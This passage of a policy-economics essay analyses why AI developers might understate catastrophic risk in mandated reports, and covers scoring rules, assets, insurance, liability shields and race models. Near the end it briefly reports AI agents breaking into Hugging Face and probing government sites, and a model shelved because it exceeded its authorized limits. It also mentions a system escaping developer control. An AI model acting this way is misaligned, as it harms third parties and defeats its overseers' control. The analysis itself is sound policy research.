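No proper scoring rule could make this lie cost the developer more than $5 billion in expectation. If there is no catastrophe, the low report scores at least as well as the honest one. If there is a catastrophe, the low report costs at most $500 billion more, and the developer believes the chance of that is only 1%. This limit, p × A, is the same as for ordinary liability.

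These comparisons also assume that the regulator can score an honest report. In the reporting game, an honest report of 1% stops the release, so nobody finds out whether the system would have caused a catastrophe. If the regulator charges nothing in that case, lying raises the developer's expected penalty under the squared-error score from zero to $4.99 billion. That is a much stronger deterrent than $40 million, but it is still only a quarter of the gain.

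Small stakes also give a developer little reason to investigate its own system. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that every proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for honestly reporting what they already know, but some give a stronger incentive than others to learn more. Suppose the example developer believes the risk is 1%, and a test would show with equal probability that it is either 2% or zero. Under the squared-error score, the test would reduce the developer's expected penalty by $50 million, so it would pay at most that much for the test. The result is worth far more to the public, since a 2% risk means $200 billion of expected harm.

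### Removing the reason to lie

Ordinary scoring rules assume that forecasters care only about their scores. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who also care about the decision that follows. In its example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner, and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

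Boutilier's solution adds a payment that cancels this interest. For the example developer, the regulator could pay $20 billion to any company whose honest report stops a release. If the developer already faced liability for catastrophes, $15 billion would be enough at a 1% risk, because the developer would expect to gain that much by lying. The developer's limited assets no longer matter, since the government pays. But companies would then have a reason to build dangerous systems, or to pretend that safe ones were dangerous, to collect the payment.

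Boutilier also shows that the payment does not have to cover the forecaster's loss, as long as it removes the gain from misreporting. A regulator that can force developers to report could therefore charge $20 billion for permission to deploy. This charge would make lying unprofitable, but it would also make releasing a safe system unprofitable.

Both schemes depend on knowing the developer's gain. Boutilier proves that if the decision-maker knows each of the forecaster's possible payoffs only to within some amount, the remaining gain from misreporting can be up to twice that amount. If the payoffs are known to within $5 billion, the example developer could still gain up to $10 billion by misreporting. A regulator could also keep its limit secret so developers would not know how far they could understate the risk. Boutilier finds that this weakens the incentive to misreport but does not eliminate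 it.

Another way to reward honesty, without waiting for a catastrophe, is to compare a developer's answer with those of other experts. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a government program that would charge developers according to risk estimates from a survey of experts, including the developers. It would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answers and predict what others will answer, and they earn more for answers that are more common than people predicted. Honesty is each respondent's best strategy if they expect enough of the others to be honest.

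Trout recognizes that developers would still want to underreport, because lower estimates mean lower fees. He suggests making the payments much larger or ignoring a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. He would also make sure that most respondents were independent experts and impose heavy fines for collusion.

In the reporting game, the first suggestion would require payments on the scale of the $20 billion gain. The second works for Trout's survey because outside experts know something about the broad classes of systems it covers, such as those trained with a given amount of computing power. But if the question is whether one particular system is safe, only the developer has run the tests, so ignoring its answer would discard the most useful information.

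### Proving what a developer believed

Fining a false report when someone discovers it is the most promising of these approaches for a developer with limited assets, but it works only if someone can prove the lie. Vague wording makes that difficult, and courts have their own rules about when a statement of opinion counts as false.

Establishing what the developer believed is harder still, because a company has no single belief. Its safety team might put the risk at 3% while its chief executive puts it at 0.1%. If the report gives 0.1%, the chief executive can say this was the company's considered view and the safety team was too pessimistic. There may be no test that shows who was right. A company that expects an investigation can also tell its staff not to write estimates down, or choose a method it knows will produce a low number.

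The obvious objection to the second honesty condition is therefore that q may be close to zero for private beliefs. If investigators could prove only one in a hundred lies about private beliefs, even a $500 billion fine would cost the example developer $5 billion in expectation. Below a 4% chance of detection, no fine it could pay would make honesty more profitable than lying. The reporting laws are too new for anyone to know the actual detection rate.

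The best response is probably to punish false statements that can be checked against records. A law could require named staff to write down a numerical risk estimate before each release, and treat a lower estimate in the public report as a violation. It could also require developers to disclose the results of specified tests, which an auditor could check against the computer logs. The chance of catching a company that hides a test result might be 25% even if the chance of proving what its executives thought is 1%.

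This makes the report easier to check, but it also narrows what the penalty covers. A developer could disclose every required result and still understate what the results imply. It would also have a reason to avoid tests the law did not require, since it would have to record any bad results.

A regulator can get some evidence of a developer's honesty from repeated forecasts, without access to its files. Suppose a company forecast 500 possible minor incidents, such as a particular safeguard failing within a month, and gave each a probability of 0.1%. If those probabilities were right and the incidents were independent, the chance of three or more happening would be about 1.4%. If the true probability of each was 1%, the chance would be about 88%. A regulator that investigated every company with three or more incidents would therefore catch most companies that understated these risks tenfold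 and investigate few that estimated them accurately.

But this check works best for frequent events. A developer could build a good record by forecasting its minor incidents accurately, then lie about the risk of a catastrophe too rare to check this way.

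## What could be collected from an AI developer after a catastrophe

Every threshold for the example developer depends on its $500 billion in recoverable assets, an invented figure. Real developers may have more or less, and whether any of them is judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss.

### A $20 billion test

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, by Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, examines whether leading developers could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion. Trout chose that amount because it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. The largest property and liability policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, appear to run to a few billion dollars each, and a company with several might have total coverage in the low tens of billions. He was testing where insurance could make a difference, and deliberately left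 open how much damage an AI catastrophe might do.

Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay a bill of about $20 billion, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. Most start-ups could not. Cohere, for example, was taking in about $100 million a year in mid-2025, so the bill would have equaled about 200 years of its revenue. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither probably had enough cash at hand, but both might have raised it unless their investors panicked and tried to withdraw their money. He thought xAI was more likely to be able to pay because Elon Musk backed it and it had a huge supercomputer, although he could not tell whether it owned or rented the chips.

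Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that a shortage of assets is not the industry's main problem. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently, and he is probably right. But $80 billion would cover less than 1% of a $10 trillion loss, so we can learn little from the thought experiment about a loss that large.

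Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, starts from the size of the harm instead. He cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and he argues that an AI system could help someone cause something worse than either. The pandemic figure is 800 times the $20 billion liability that Trout tested. Friedman concludes that no AI company could pay for a catastrophe on this scale, which is compatible with Trout's finding that several could pay $20 billion.

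### Developers' finances in late 2026

Trout's figures for the start-ups are far out of date. He valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, but its initial public offering, priced at $83 a share on November 18, 2026, valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

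Anthropic also has a lot of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the registration statement that U.S. companies must file before selling shares to the public. It reports that Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on June 30. The offering then raised $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who were selling. Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever* adds a private sale of $26 billion in shares at the same price. Anthropic's total comes to about $237 billion, before fees and anything the company has earned or spent since June.

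OpenAI is still private and does not have to publish its accounts. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) notes that it raised $122 billion in March, and Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, which relays a CNBC report, puts the November round at $15 billion. The same report gives third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. If investors have paid over everything they promised and cash is running out at about the rate of those losses, OpenAI probably has somewhat more than $100 billion. (That revenue is equivalent to $40 billion a year, well below the nearly $70 billion that Axios's unnamed sources reported in September. Fast growth or a different definition might explain part of the gap.)

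xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which listed in June at a value of $1.77 trillion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Whether xAI's victims could reach SpaceX's money depends on the rules for parent companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore both pay Trout's $20 billion today, though Trout doubted this in 2025. The table compares larger losses with Anthropic's cash, the example developer's hypothetical assets, and Anthropic's entire market value at the offering price, as if victims could collect all of it.

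| Loss | Paid from $237 billion (Anthropic's cash) | Paid from $500 billion (the example developer, invented) | Paid from $1.5 trillion (Anthropic's market value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion, Trout's test | All | All | All |
| $125 billion, Hurricane Katrina | All | All | All |
| $1 trillion | 24% | 50% | All |
| $10 trillion, the example catastrophe | 2.4% | 5% | 15% |
| $16 trillion, the pandemic's cost to the U.S. | 1.5% | 3% | 9% |
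| Human extinction | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

A well-funded developer could in principle pay for a disaster the size of Katrina, which is more than Friedman acknowledged. But he is right that a developer could not cover losses in the trillions. That would be true even if victims could collect its entire market value, which they could not.

### Why market value overstates recoverable assets

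Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 the day after the company priced them at $83, and Moran put its value at around $2 trillion. The rise added about half a trillion dollars to the company's market value without adding that amount to its assets. A market value is mostly investors' estimate of future profits, and it can drop as quickly as it rises. *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hoped for a valuation of $1.5 trillion before enthusiasm for AI companies cooled within about a month.

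Much of an AI company's value lies in its algorithms and know-how, and Trout points out that such assets often fetch little when a company defaults. Even a very valuable model could suddenly become unsellable if it had helped to kill thousands of people and governments forbade anyone to run it. Staff could also leave, since many of them work in California, which does not enforce non-compete clauses. Within days of OpenAI's board removing Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft.

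Victims could force the sale of a developer's data centers and chips, but developers rent many of theirs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, describes a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle owes about $35 billion, so its lenders would have a stronger claim to the chips than anyone Anthropic had harmed.

Other creditors would also want the cash. Under U.S. bankruptcy law, lenders with collateral generally collect first, up to its value. Accident victims usually have no collateral, so they share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors in proportion to what each is owed. Business Today reports that Anthropic's computing commitments alone exceed $450 billion by 2030, with another $450 billion due by 2045.

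If Anthropic went bankrupt with $237 billion in cash, owing victims $125 billion and suppliers $450 billion, the victims would hold 22% of the claims and collect about $52 billion, or 41 cents on the dollar. This example is pessimistic, because suppliers could rent their computers to somebody else and claim less, and a company with Anthropic's revenue might pay a $125 billion judgment over time without going bankrupt. If the victims were owed $10 trillion, they would collect about 96% of the cash despite the suppliers' claims, but that would cover only 2.3% of their losses.

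A regulator would recover a smaller share of its claim than the victims would, because in a U.S. liquidation, fines that do not compensate anyone for a loss, such as a fine for a false risk report, rank behind ordinary creditors' claims.

The event that creates the debt also shrinks the company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warns investors in its filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slow growth could strain its finances and raise the risk of default.

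A catastrophe would damage Anthropic's finances much more than slow growth would. If the company lost all its revenue and kept paying $70 billion a year for computing, slightly less than its commitments for the next 12 months, $237 billion would last about 3.4 years. Mass lawsuits can easily take longer. A bankruptcy filing would freeze most of the computing payments, but managers who hoped to save the company might delay filing.

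Trout's suggestion that a developer could raise money to pay its victims works only if the losses are small relative to the company's value. Investors might put $20 billion into a company that would be worth hundreds of billions after paying its victims, but nobody would invest in one that owed $10 trillion, because the new money would go to the victims.

So $500 billion is a generous assumption for Anthropic or OpenAI, though perhaps not for Alphabet or Microsoft. With $237 billion to lose, the example developer would profit from understating any risk up to about 8.4%, instead of 4%. If only $100 billion were left by the time of a verdict, that threshold would rise to 20%.

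### Insurance

Developers have little insurance against large losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks (summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*). That is 1.5% of Trout's test liability and about 0.002% of the pandemic's cost. OpenAI was considering "self-insurance", which means setting aside some of its investors' money to pay claims. Anthropic was already using its own funds toward a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Self-insurance may help a company plan, but it adds nothing to what victims can collect, because the money already belonged to the company.

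A year later, Anthropic similarly told investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have a legal reason to list every conceivable risk in these filings, so the warning isn't evidence that a catastrophe is likely. But insurers' finances do support the claim about capacity. Trout puts the combined surplus of all U.S. property and casualty insurers, the capital they hold beyond what they expect to pay out, at around $1.1 trillion. If they spent all of it on one event, they would cover about 7% of the pandemic's cost and have no surplus left for other losses.

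Ordinary business policies might pay for some smaller AI accidents. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from "silent" cover, under policies that do not mention AI. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favor, so insurers may owe more than they intended. To close this gap, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The article notes that insurers have made only limited use of these exclusions so far. It advises worrying more about older exclusions, for cyber incidents or professional services, that insurers could apply to AI.

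Most of the limits on insurance for catastrophes already come from older exclusions. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions apply to several of the disasters that lawmakers have in mind when they require risk reports. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer explicit AI cover worth billions of dollars by 2030 if they cooperate, but that the worst cases would need special institutions, including government backstops.

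A $20 billion insurance policy would let victims collect $20 billion more, but the developer would have no more to lose than before because the insurer would pay. Insurance can make a developer more careful only through the price and conditions the insurer sets, and that influence is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

### Liability shields

A legislature can also decide that victims may not collect at all. Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by their frontier models, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer must have published safety, security and transparency reports, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified in favor of the bill, according to an April 2026 WIRED article reposted on SoylentNews.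 An OpenAI spokesperson said that such bills focus on reducing the most serious harms while still letting people and businesses use the technology, and that they help avoid a patchwork of state rules.

The bill would leave a developer fully liable for a $500 million accident, which it could afford, but shield it from liability for a $10 trillion catastrophe. Companies would have a strong reason to publish a report, since they would lose the shield without one, but the bill would do little to make the report true. A developer that knowingly understated its risk might count as reckless, but victims would have to prove what it believed.

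If victims of the example developer could prove recklessness only one time in four, the developer's expected loss after a catastrophe would fall from $500 billion to $125 billion. Understating the risk would then be profitable whenever the risk was 16% or less, instead of 4% or less. If victims could never prove recklessness, liability would not discourage lying at all.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, which opposes the bill, said it had a slim chance of passing. He also said that 90% of the Illinois residents his group polled were against exempting AI companies from liability, though the advocacy group's wording of the question may have influenced the result. In July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which adds reporting requirements for large developers, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that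 aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has floated draft legislation to make AI developers easier to sue. Without waiting for a disaster, advocacy groups have gone to court alleging that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A law that helped victims win would make developers more likely to pay, but it would not increase the assets they could pay from.

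### Rescues

Governments may also help companies after a disaster. Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a new U.S. law gave airlines $5 billion in grants and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also limited the airlines' liability for the attacks to their insurance cover and created a public fund for the victims. Airlines could not have counted on any of these measures beforehand.

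An AI developer might expect similar help if its failure would hurt many others. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so closing one of them could disrupt a large part of the economy. Suppliers would suffer too. For example, the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt in Anthropic's chip-leasing arrangement. Friedman adds that there could be safety reasons to help, because a failing developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or its staff and technology might end up with a less scrupulous company or a foreign rival.

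A government might not rescue the developer. Voters might not forgive it for saving the company responsible for a mass-casualty disaster, and customers could move to another leading developer. The government could also keep the models running under new owners.

The effect on honesty depends on whom the government rescues. If it pays the victims but lets the shareholders lose everything, the shareholders have as much reason to be careful as before. If it saves the shareholders, they have less to lose, which Trout calls "charity hazard". If the example developer's shareholders expected a 50% chance of a rescue that covered all their losses, their expected loss would halve to $250 billion, and lying would be profitable at any risk up to 8%.

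### Extinction

Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event. If that happened, no victims would be left to sue and no court would be left to hear a case. The blogger thezvi, discussing whether to buy Anthropic's shares or its bonds, notes that both would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

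Liability therefore does nothing to discourage this part of the risk. If the example developer believes that a release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, half of it a risk of extinction, it would expect to pay victims $2.5 billion instead of $5 billion. The owners would still lose their company in an extinction, along with their lives, which is a powerful reason for caution. But they would face that loss under any law, and no penalty for a false report could add to it.

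Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but he expects many precautions to reduce both extinction risk and the risk of smaller catastrophes. That seems right for some, such as better security around a model or better tests for dangerous behavior, but less convincing for others. Filters that stop users from getting help with a virus, for example, would do little about a system that escaped its developer's control. Liability also gives a developer no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that would matter only if everyone were about to die.

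## What a developer stands to gain from being first

The honesty conditions compare a developer's possible losses with G, the gain from releasing a system that an honest report would have stopped. The $20 billion used for G so far is an invented figure. The real size of G depends mostly on competition, because a developer with no rivals could release the same system a few months later and lose little.

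### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

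A team's payoff is 1 if its own system works and 0 after any disaster. If a rival's system works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With n equally careful teams, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. These effects balance when

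s = µ / (e × n),

and if that number exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety.

With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, keeping µ = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
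|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that probably won't win loses little by cutting corners. Enmity between teams also raises the risk. Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities can raise it too, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind takes risks to stay ahead. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks.

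Public risk reports reveal what a developer's systems can do, so this could be an objection to them. But developers already know a good deal about their own systems, so the relevant change is from the second row of the table to the third, which can raise or lower the risk. Publication makes no difference to the risk with two bitter rivals and lowers it with two milder ones. If µ is 2 instead of 1, so that capability matters more than corner-cutting, publication raises the risk with two bitter rivals from 33% to 42%.

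### Race models with liability

The 2013 model has no courts or fines. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, adds private liability to a race between two rivals. A system worth V is safe with probability π and costs I to deploy. A catastrophe costs each rival D, whoever caused it. If the winner takes the whole market, the payoffs are

- for the rival that deploys: πV − (1 − π)D − I
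- for the rival that waits: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a rival compares deploying with letting the other side deploy. Each rival therefore deploys once πV exceeds I, however large D is. Suppose that a release would earn $20 billion after costs but carries a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would cost each rival $5 trillion. Each rival's expected loss is $50 billion, more than the release would earn. But a rival expects the same loss if the other side deploys first, so it deploys.

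Liability that falls only on the rival that deploys breaks this symmetry. Tan calculates that it would have to equal 2D, the harm to both sides, which is $10 trillion in this example, and accepts that nobody could post that much. The developer can lose only $500 billion, which adds $5 billion to its expected cost of deploying, so it still deploys.

The alternative is to reduce the gain from being first. If the loser were guaranteed half the market, neither developer would gain anything by going first. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement to share the winner's profits, and argues that it would work best alongside liability.

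Tan's cancellation depends on assuming that the rival is about to deploy an equally risky system. In other models, rivals respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. They race if the danger is low, but greater danger, faster safety research and more patience all favor pausing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high risk of disaster want to stop only if their rivals stop too. If they cannot reliably observe one another, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. The size of the danger affects the race in both of these models but not in Tan's.

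### What the gain consists of

The most obvious part of G is market share. A developer that releases first can sign up customers before its rivals have anything comparable. Another part is valuation, which matters because AI companies raise money and pay staff with their own shares. But a valuation already includes expected future profits, so adding the profits from extra customers to the rise in valuation would count much of the same money twice.

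For a loss-making company, G may include survival. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that a start-up that misses its growth targets can lose its investors and then close or be sold. Managers who fall behind therefore have a reason to cut corners. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support, since it linked unsafe choices to a player's position in the race. But that finding came from exploratory analysis, and the players' choices endangered only themselves.

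Leaders may also want power, or believe that they have a mission. Trout notes that the heads of the leading companies say artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, could transform or destroy civilization. For their incentives, believing this matters more than being right about it. Someone who thinks that winning decides humanity's future might accept losing an entire company, which is the most a fine can take, for a better chance of winning.

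A sense of mission can also favor honesty. A leader who cared about the victims would count the full $10 trillion of harm. At a 1% risk, the expected harm is $100 billion, five times the example developer's gain. Such a leader would hold the system back unless they believed a rival would release something as bad or worse.

The gain from being first can also make a risk report less reliable by encouraging developers to test less before release. Trout cites press reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. A developer that cuts its testing from two months to two weeks may never find the result it would have been tempted to hide.

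### What a delay costs

An honest report may only delay a release, so G is often the cost of a delay. One way to estimate that cost is to start from revenue. Assume a developer takes in $70 billion a year, the rate that Axios's unnamed sources gave for OpenAI in September. Sherwood News reported earlier in 2026 that the company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion ("OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says"), so it may have more than tripled within a year.

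Assume also that the delay freezes revenue at its current level, that growth then resumes at the old pace, and that the developer keeps half of each dollar of revenue after paying the cost of serving customers. The table shows the profit lost over one year if revenue would otherwise have doubled or tripled.

The last column uses a different method, based on Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three labs racing for a prize that makes up half of the industry's final value. If one lab delays by a month, its chance of winning the prize falls and its payoff comes later, which together reduce its expected value by about 2.7%. The column applies Gan's formula to a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its offering price, and leaves out any reduction in the risk of catastrophe from the delay.

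| Length of delay | Profit lost if revenue would have doubled | Profit lost if revenue would have tripled | Company value lost, using Gan's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $1.3 billion | $2.6 billion | $19 billion |
| One month | $2.8 billion | $5.4 billion | $41 billion |
| Three months | $7.3 billion | $14 billion | $118 billion |
| Six months | $12 billion | $23 billion | $225 billion |

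The estimates differ widely because the profit columns cover only one year and assume no customer leaves for good, while in Gan's formula a lost month is a permanent setback in a contest for a huge prize. The profit figures would be more than 40% lower if OpenAI's revenue were closer to $40 billion a year, as its third-quarter results suggest.

Gan's figure is the less reliable of the two, because Gan did not measure how much a head start matters but chose a value that makes the labs race as fast as an existing scenario assumed they would. If the labs race for other reasons, such as a leader's convictions, a month's head start is probably worth less than Gan's figure.

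The example developer's $20 billion therefore corresponds to about two weeks of delay under Gan's formula, or nearly five months if revenue would have tripled. That figure is reasonable for a short delay but may be far too low for a long one. If a three-month delay cost $118 billion, the example developer would profit from understating any risk up to about 24%, instead of 4%.

### Would $80 billion in cash change anything?

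Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much the same if they had to hold $80 billion in cash reserves. He therefore looks for stronger influences on their behavior than a shortage of assets, such as the race for market share and the leaders' beliefs.

But the judgment-proof model makes the same prediction. Suppose a chief executive cares only about money and believes a release carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. An extra $80 billion at stake raises the expected loss by $800 million, far less than a $20 billion gain. At that risk, the company would need to have $2 trillion at stake before honesty became the more profitable choice. The thought experiment therefore cannot distinguish an executive who ignores liability from one who has calculated that $80 billion is too little to matter.

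Accidents aside, the requirement might still slow a developer down, because it could not spend the money it sets aside on computing power to train new models faster. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and setting aside $80 billion would have tied up about two-thirds of that.

When losses reach trillions, a developer can both lack the assets to cover them and be driven by other motives, so fixing one problem would leave the other.

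### The belief that a rival would build it anyway

A developer may tell itself that holding back a dangerous system would achieve nothing, because a rival will soon release a similar one that is at least as dangerous. If it also believes that releasing first will keep the rival's system out of use, it may conclude that understating the risk would make the world safer, or at least no worse.

According to Tan, a player that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's gains an extra "saviour premium" from going first, equal to the cost of a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between their risks. If the example developer puts its own risk at 1% and its rival's at 1.5%, the premium on $10 trillion of harm is $50 billion, more than twice G. This argument for going first depends on a difference of half a percentage point, and nobody can estimate these risks that precisely, especially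 for a competitor's unreleased system.

A rival may plausibly release a similar system even if the developer holds back, but the timing matters. If the rival is three months behind, waiting gives everyone three more months of safety research. The rival's pace may also depend on the developer's. In Gan's model, when one of the three labs almost stops its capability research, the others cut the share of their computing power that they spend on it from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if a common rule binds every lab. Gan stresses that these numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts, and smaller acts of restraint can make rivals speed up under some assumptions. Under a reporting law, an honest rival with a dangerous system would have to stop too, so a developer that still expects the rival to release must assume that the rival will lie or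 that the law doesn't reach it. That expectation is strongest for a foreign competitor, which the law might not reach.

A developer tempted to lie about its system's risk has reason to doubt that a rival's system will be at least as dangerous. Tan observes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all justified racing by claiming to be safer than somebody else. They cannot all be the safest. The developer's own tests also put its system's risk above the limit, and it has no such evidence about its rival's.

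The weakest step in the argument for releasing first is the claim that it will keep the rival's system out of use. This holds if the winner takes everything, as Tan assumes, but several companies currently sell competing models. If both systems reach the market and each carries an independent 1% risk, the developer's release raises the total risk from 1% to almost 2%.

Even if all three premises were true, they would support releasing the system, not lying about its risk. The developer could report a 1% risk and argue openly that a rival's system would be worse, which would give the regulator a reason to investigate the rival. A false report would hide the problem from the only body that might be able to stop both companies.

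### What developers did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

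The revised pledge applies when a developer would lose little by pausing, as when it is far ahead of its rivals. In a close race, a developer would lose a lot by pausing, so that is when it has the strongest reason to understate a risk. In Anthropic's favor, it made the change publicly, and it might not have kept an unconditional promise in a close race.

Later in the year, developers delayed training even though the race was close. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) for two weeks. Axios covered the decision in August in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face". OpenAI's "Path to Astra" (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic's "Improving our alignment and security efforts"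 (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

OpenAI paused the training of its latest models in late September, according to the Associated Press article "OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...". Days later, the Reuters article "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits.

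These decisions are evidence against the most pessimistic race models, in which no developer ever waits. By the estimates above, delaying a release by two weeks would cost a company of OpenAI's size between about $1 billion and $19 billion. A pause in training may cost less, because the company can keep selling its existing models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, between its two training pauses.

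Most of the pauses, however, are weak evidence about honest reporting. They followed incidents that outsiders knew about or would probably discover, so the developers had little chance of hiding the problem and much to gain from a visible response. The shelved model is better evidence because the problem appeared in internal tests before release, but a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. Trout argues that competition encourages companies to fix faults customers would notice, but does much less to prevent rare catastrophes that customers never see. It would be stronger evidence if a developer acted on a private 1% risk estimate and withheld a model its customers would have loved.

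Rivals also appeared to respond to each other. After Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, as Yeni Şafak reported in "Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development". The White House accord later that month committed six companies to safety controls and audits but did not limit the speed of development. Gan expects the accord to leave the incentive to race unchanged.

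### Withdrawing permission to deploy

To set a fine high enough to deter false reports, a regulator must estimate G. A regulator that can forbid deployment doesn't need that estimate. If it always discovered a false report before release, the developer would earn nothing by lying, whether G was $20 billion or $200 billion, and the size of the developer's assets would not matter.

A ban must also carry a penalty, because the regulator may not detect the lie. If the regulator has a 25% chance of catching it before release, the example developer still expects to gain $15 billion by lying, compared with nothing for an honest report. A $60 billion fine would cancel that gain, whereas an $80 billion fine would be needed without the ban.

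A regulator could also suspend the developer's existing products. With $70 billion in annual revenue and the 50% margin assumed earlier, the developer would lose $35 billion in profit for each year of suspension. This penalty can hurt even a judgment-proof company because it blocks future income instead of collecting a debt.

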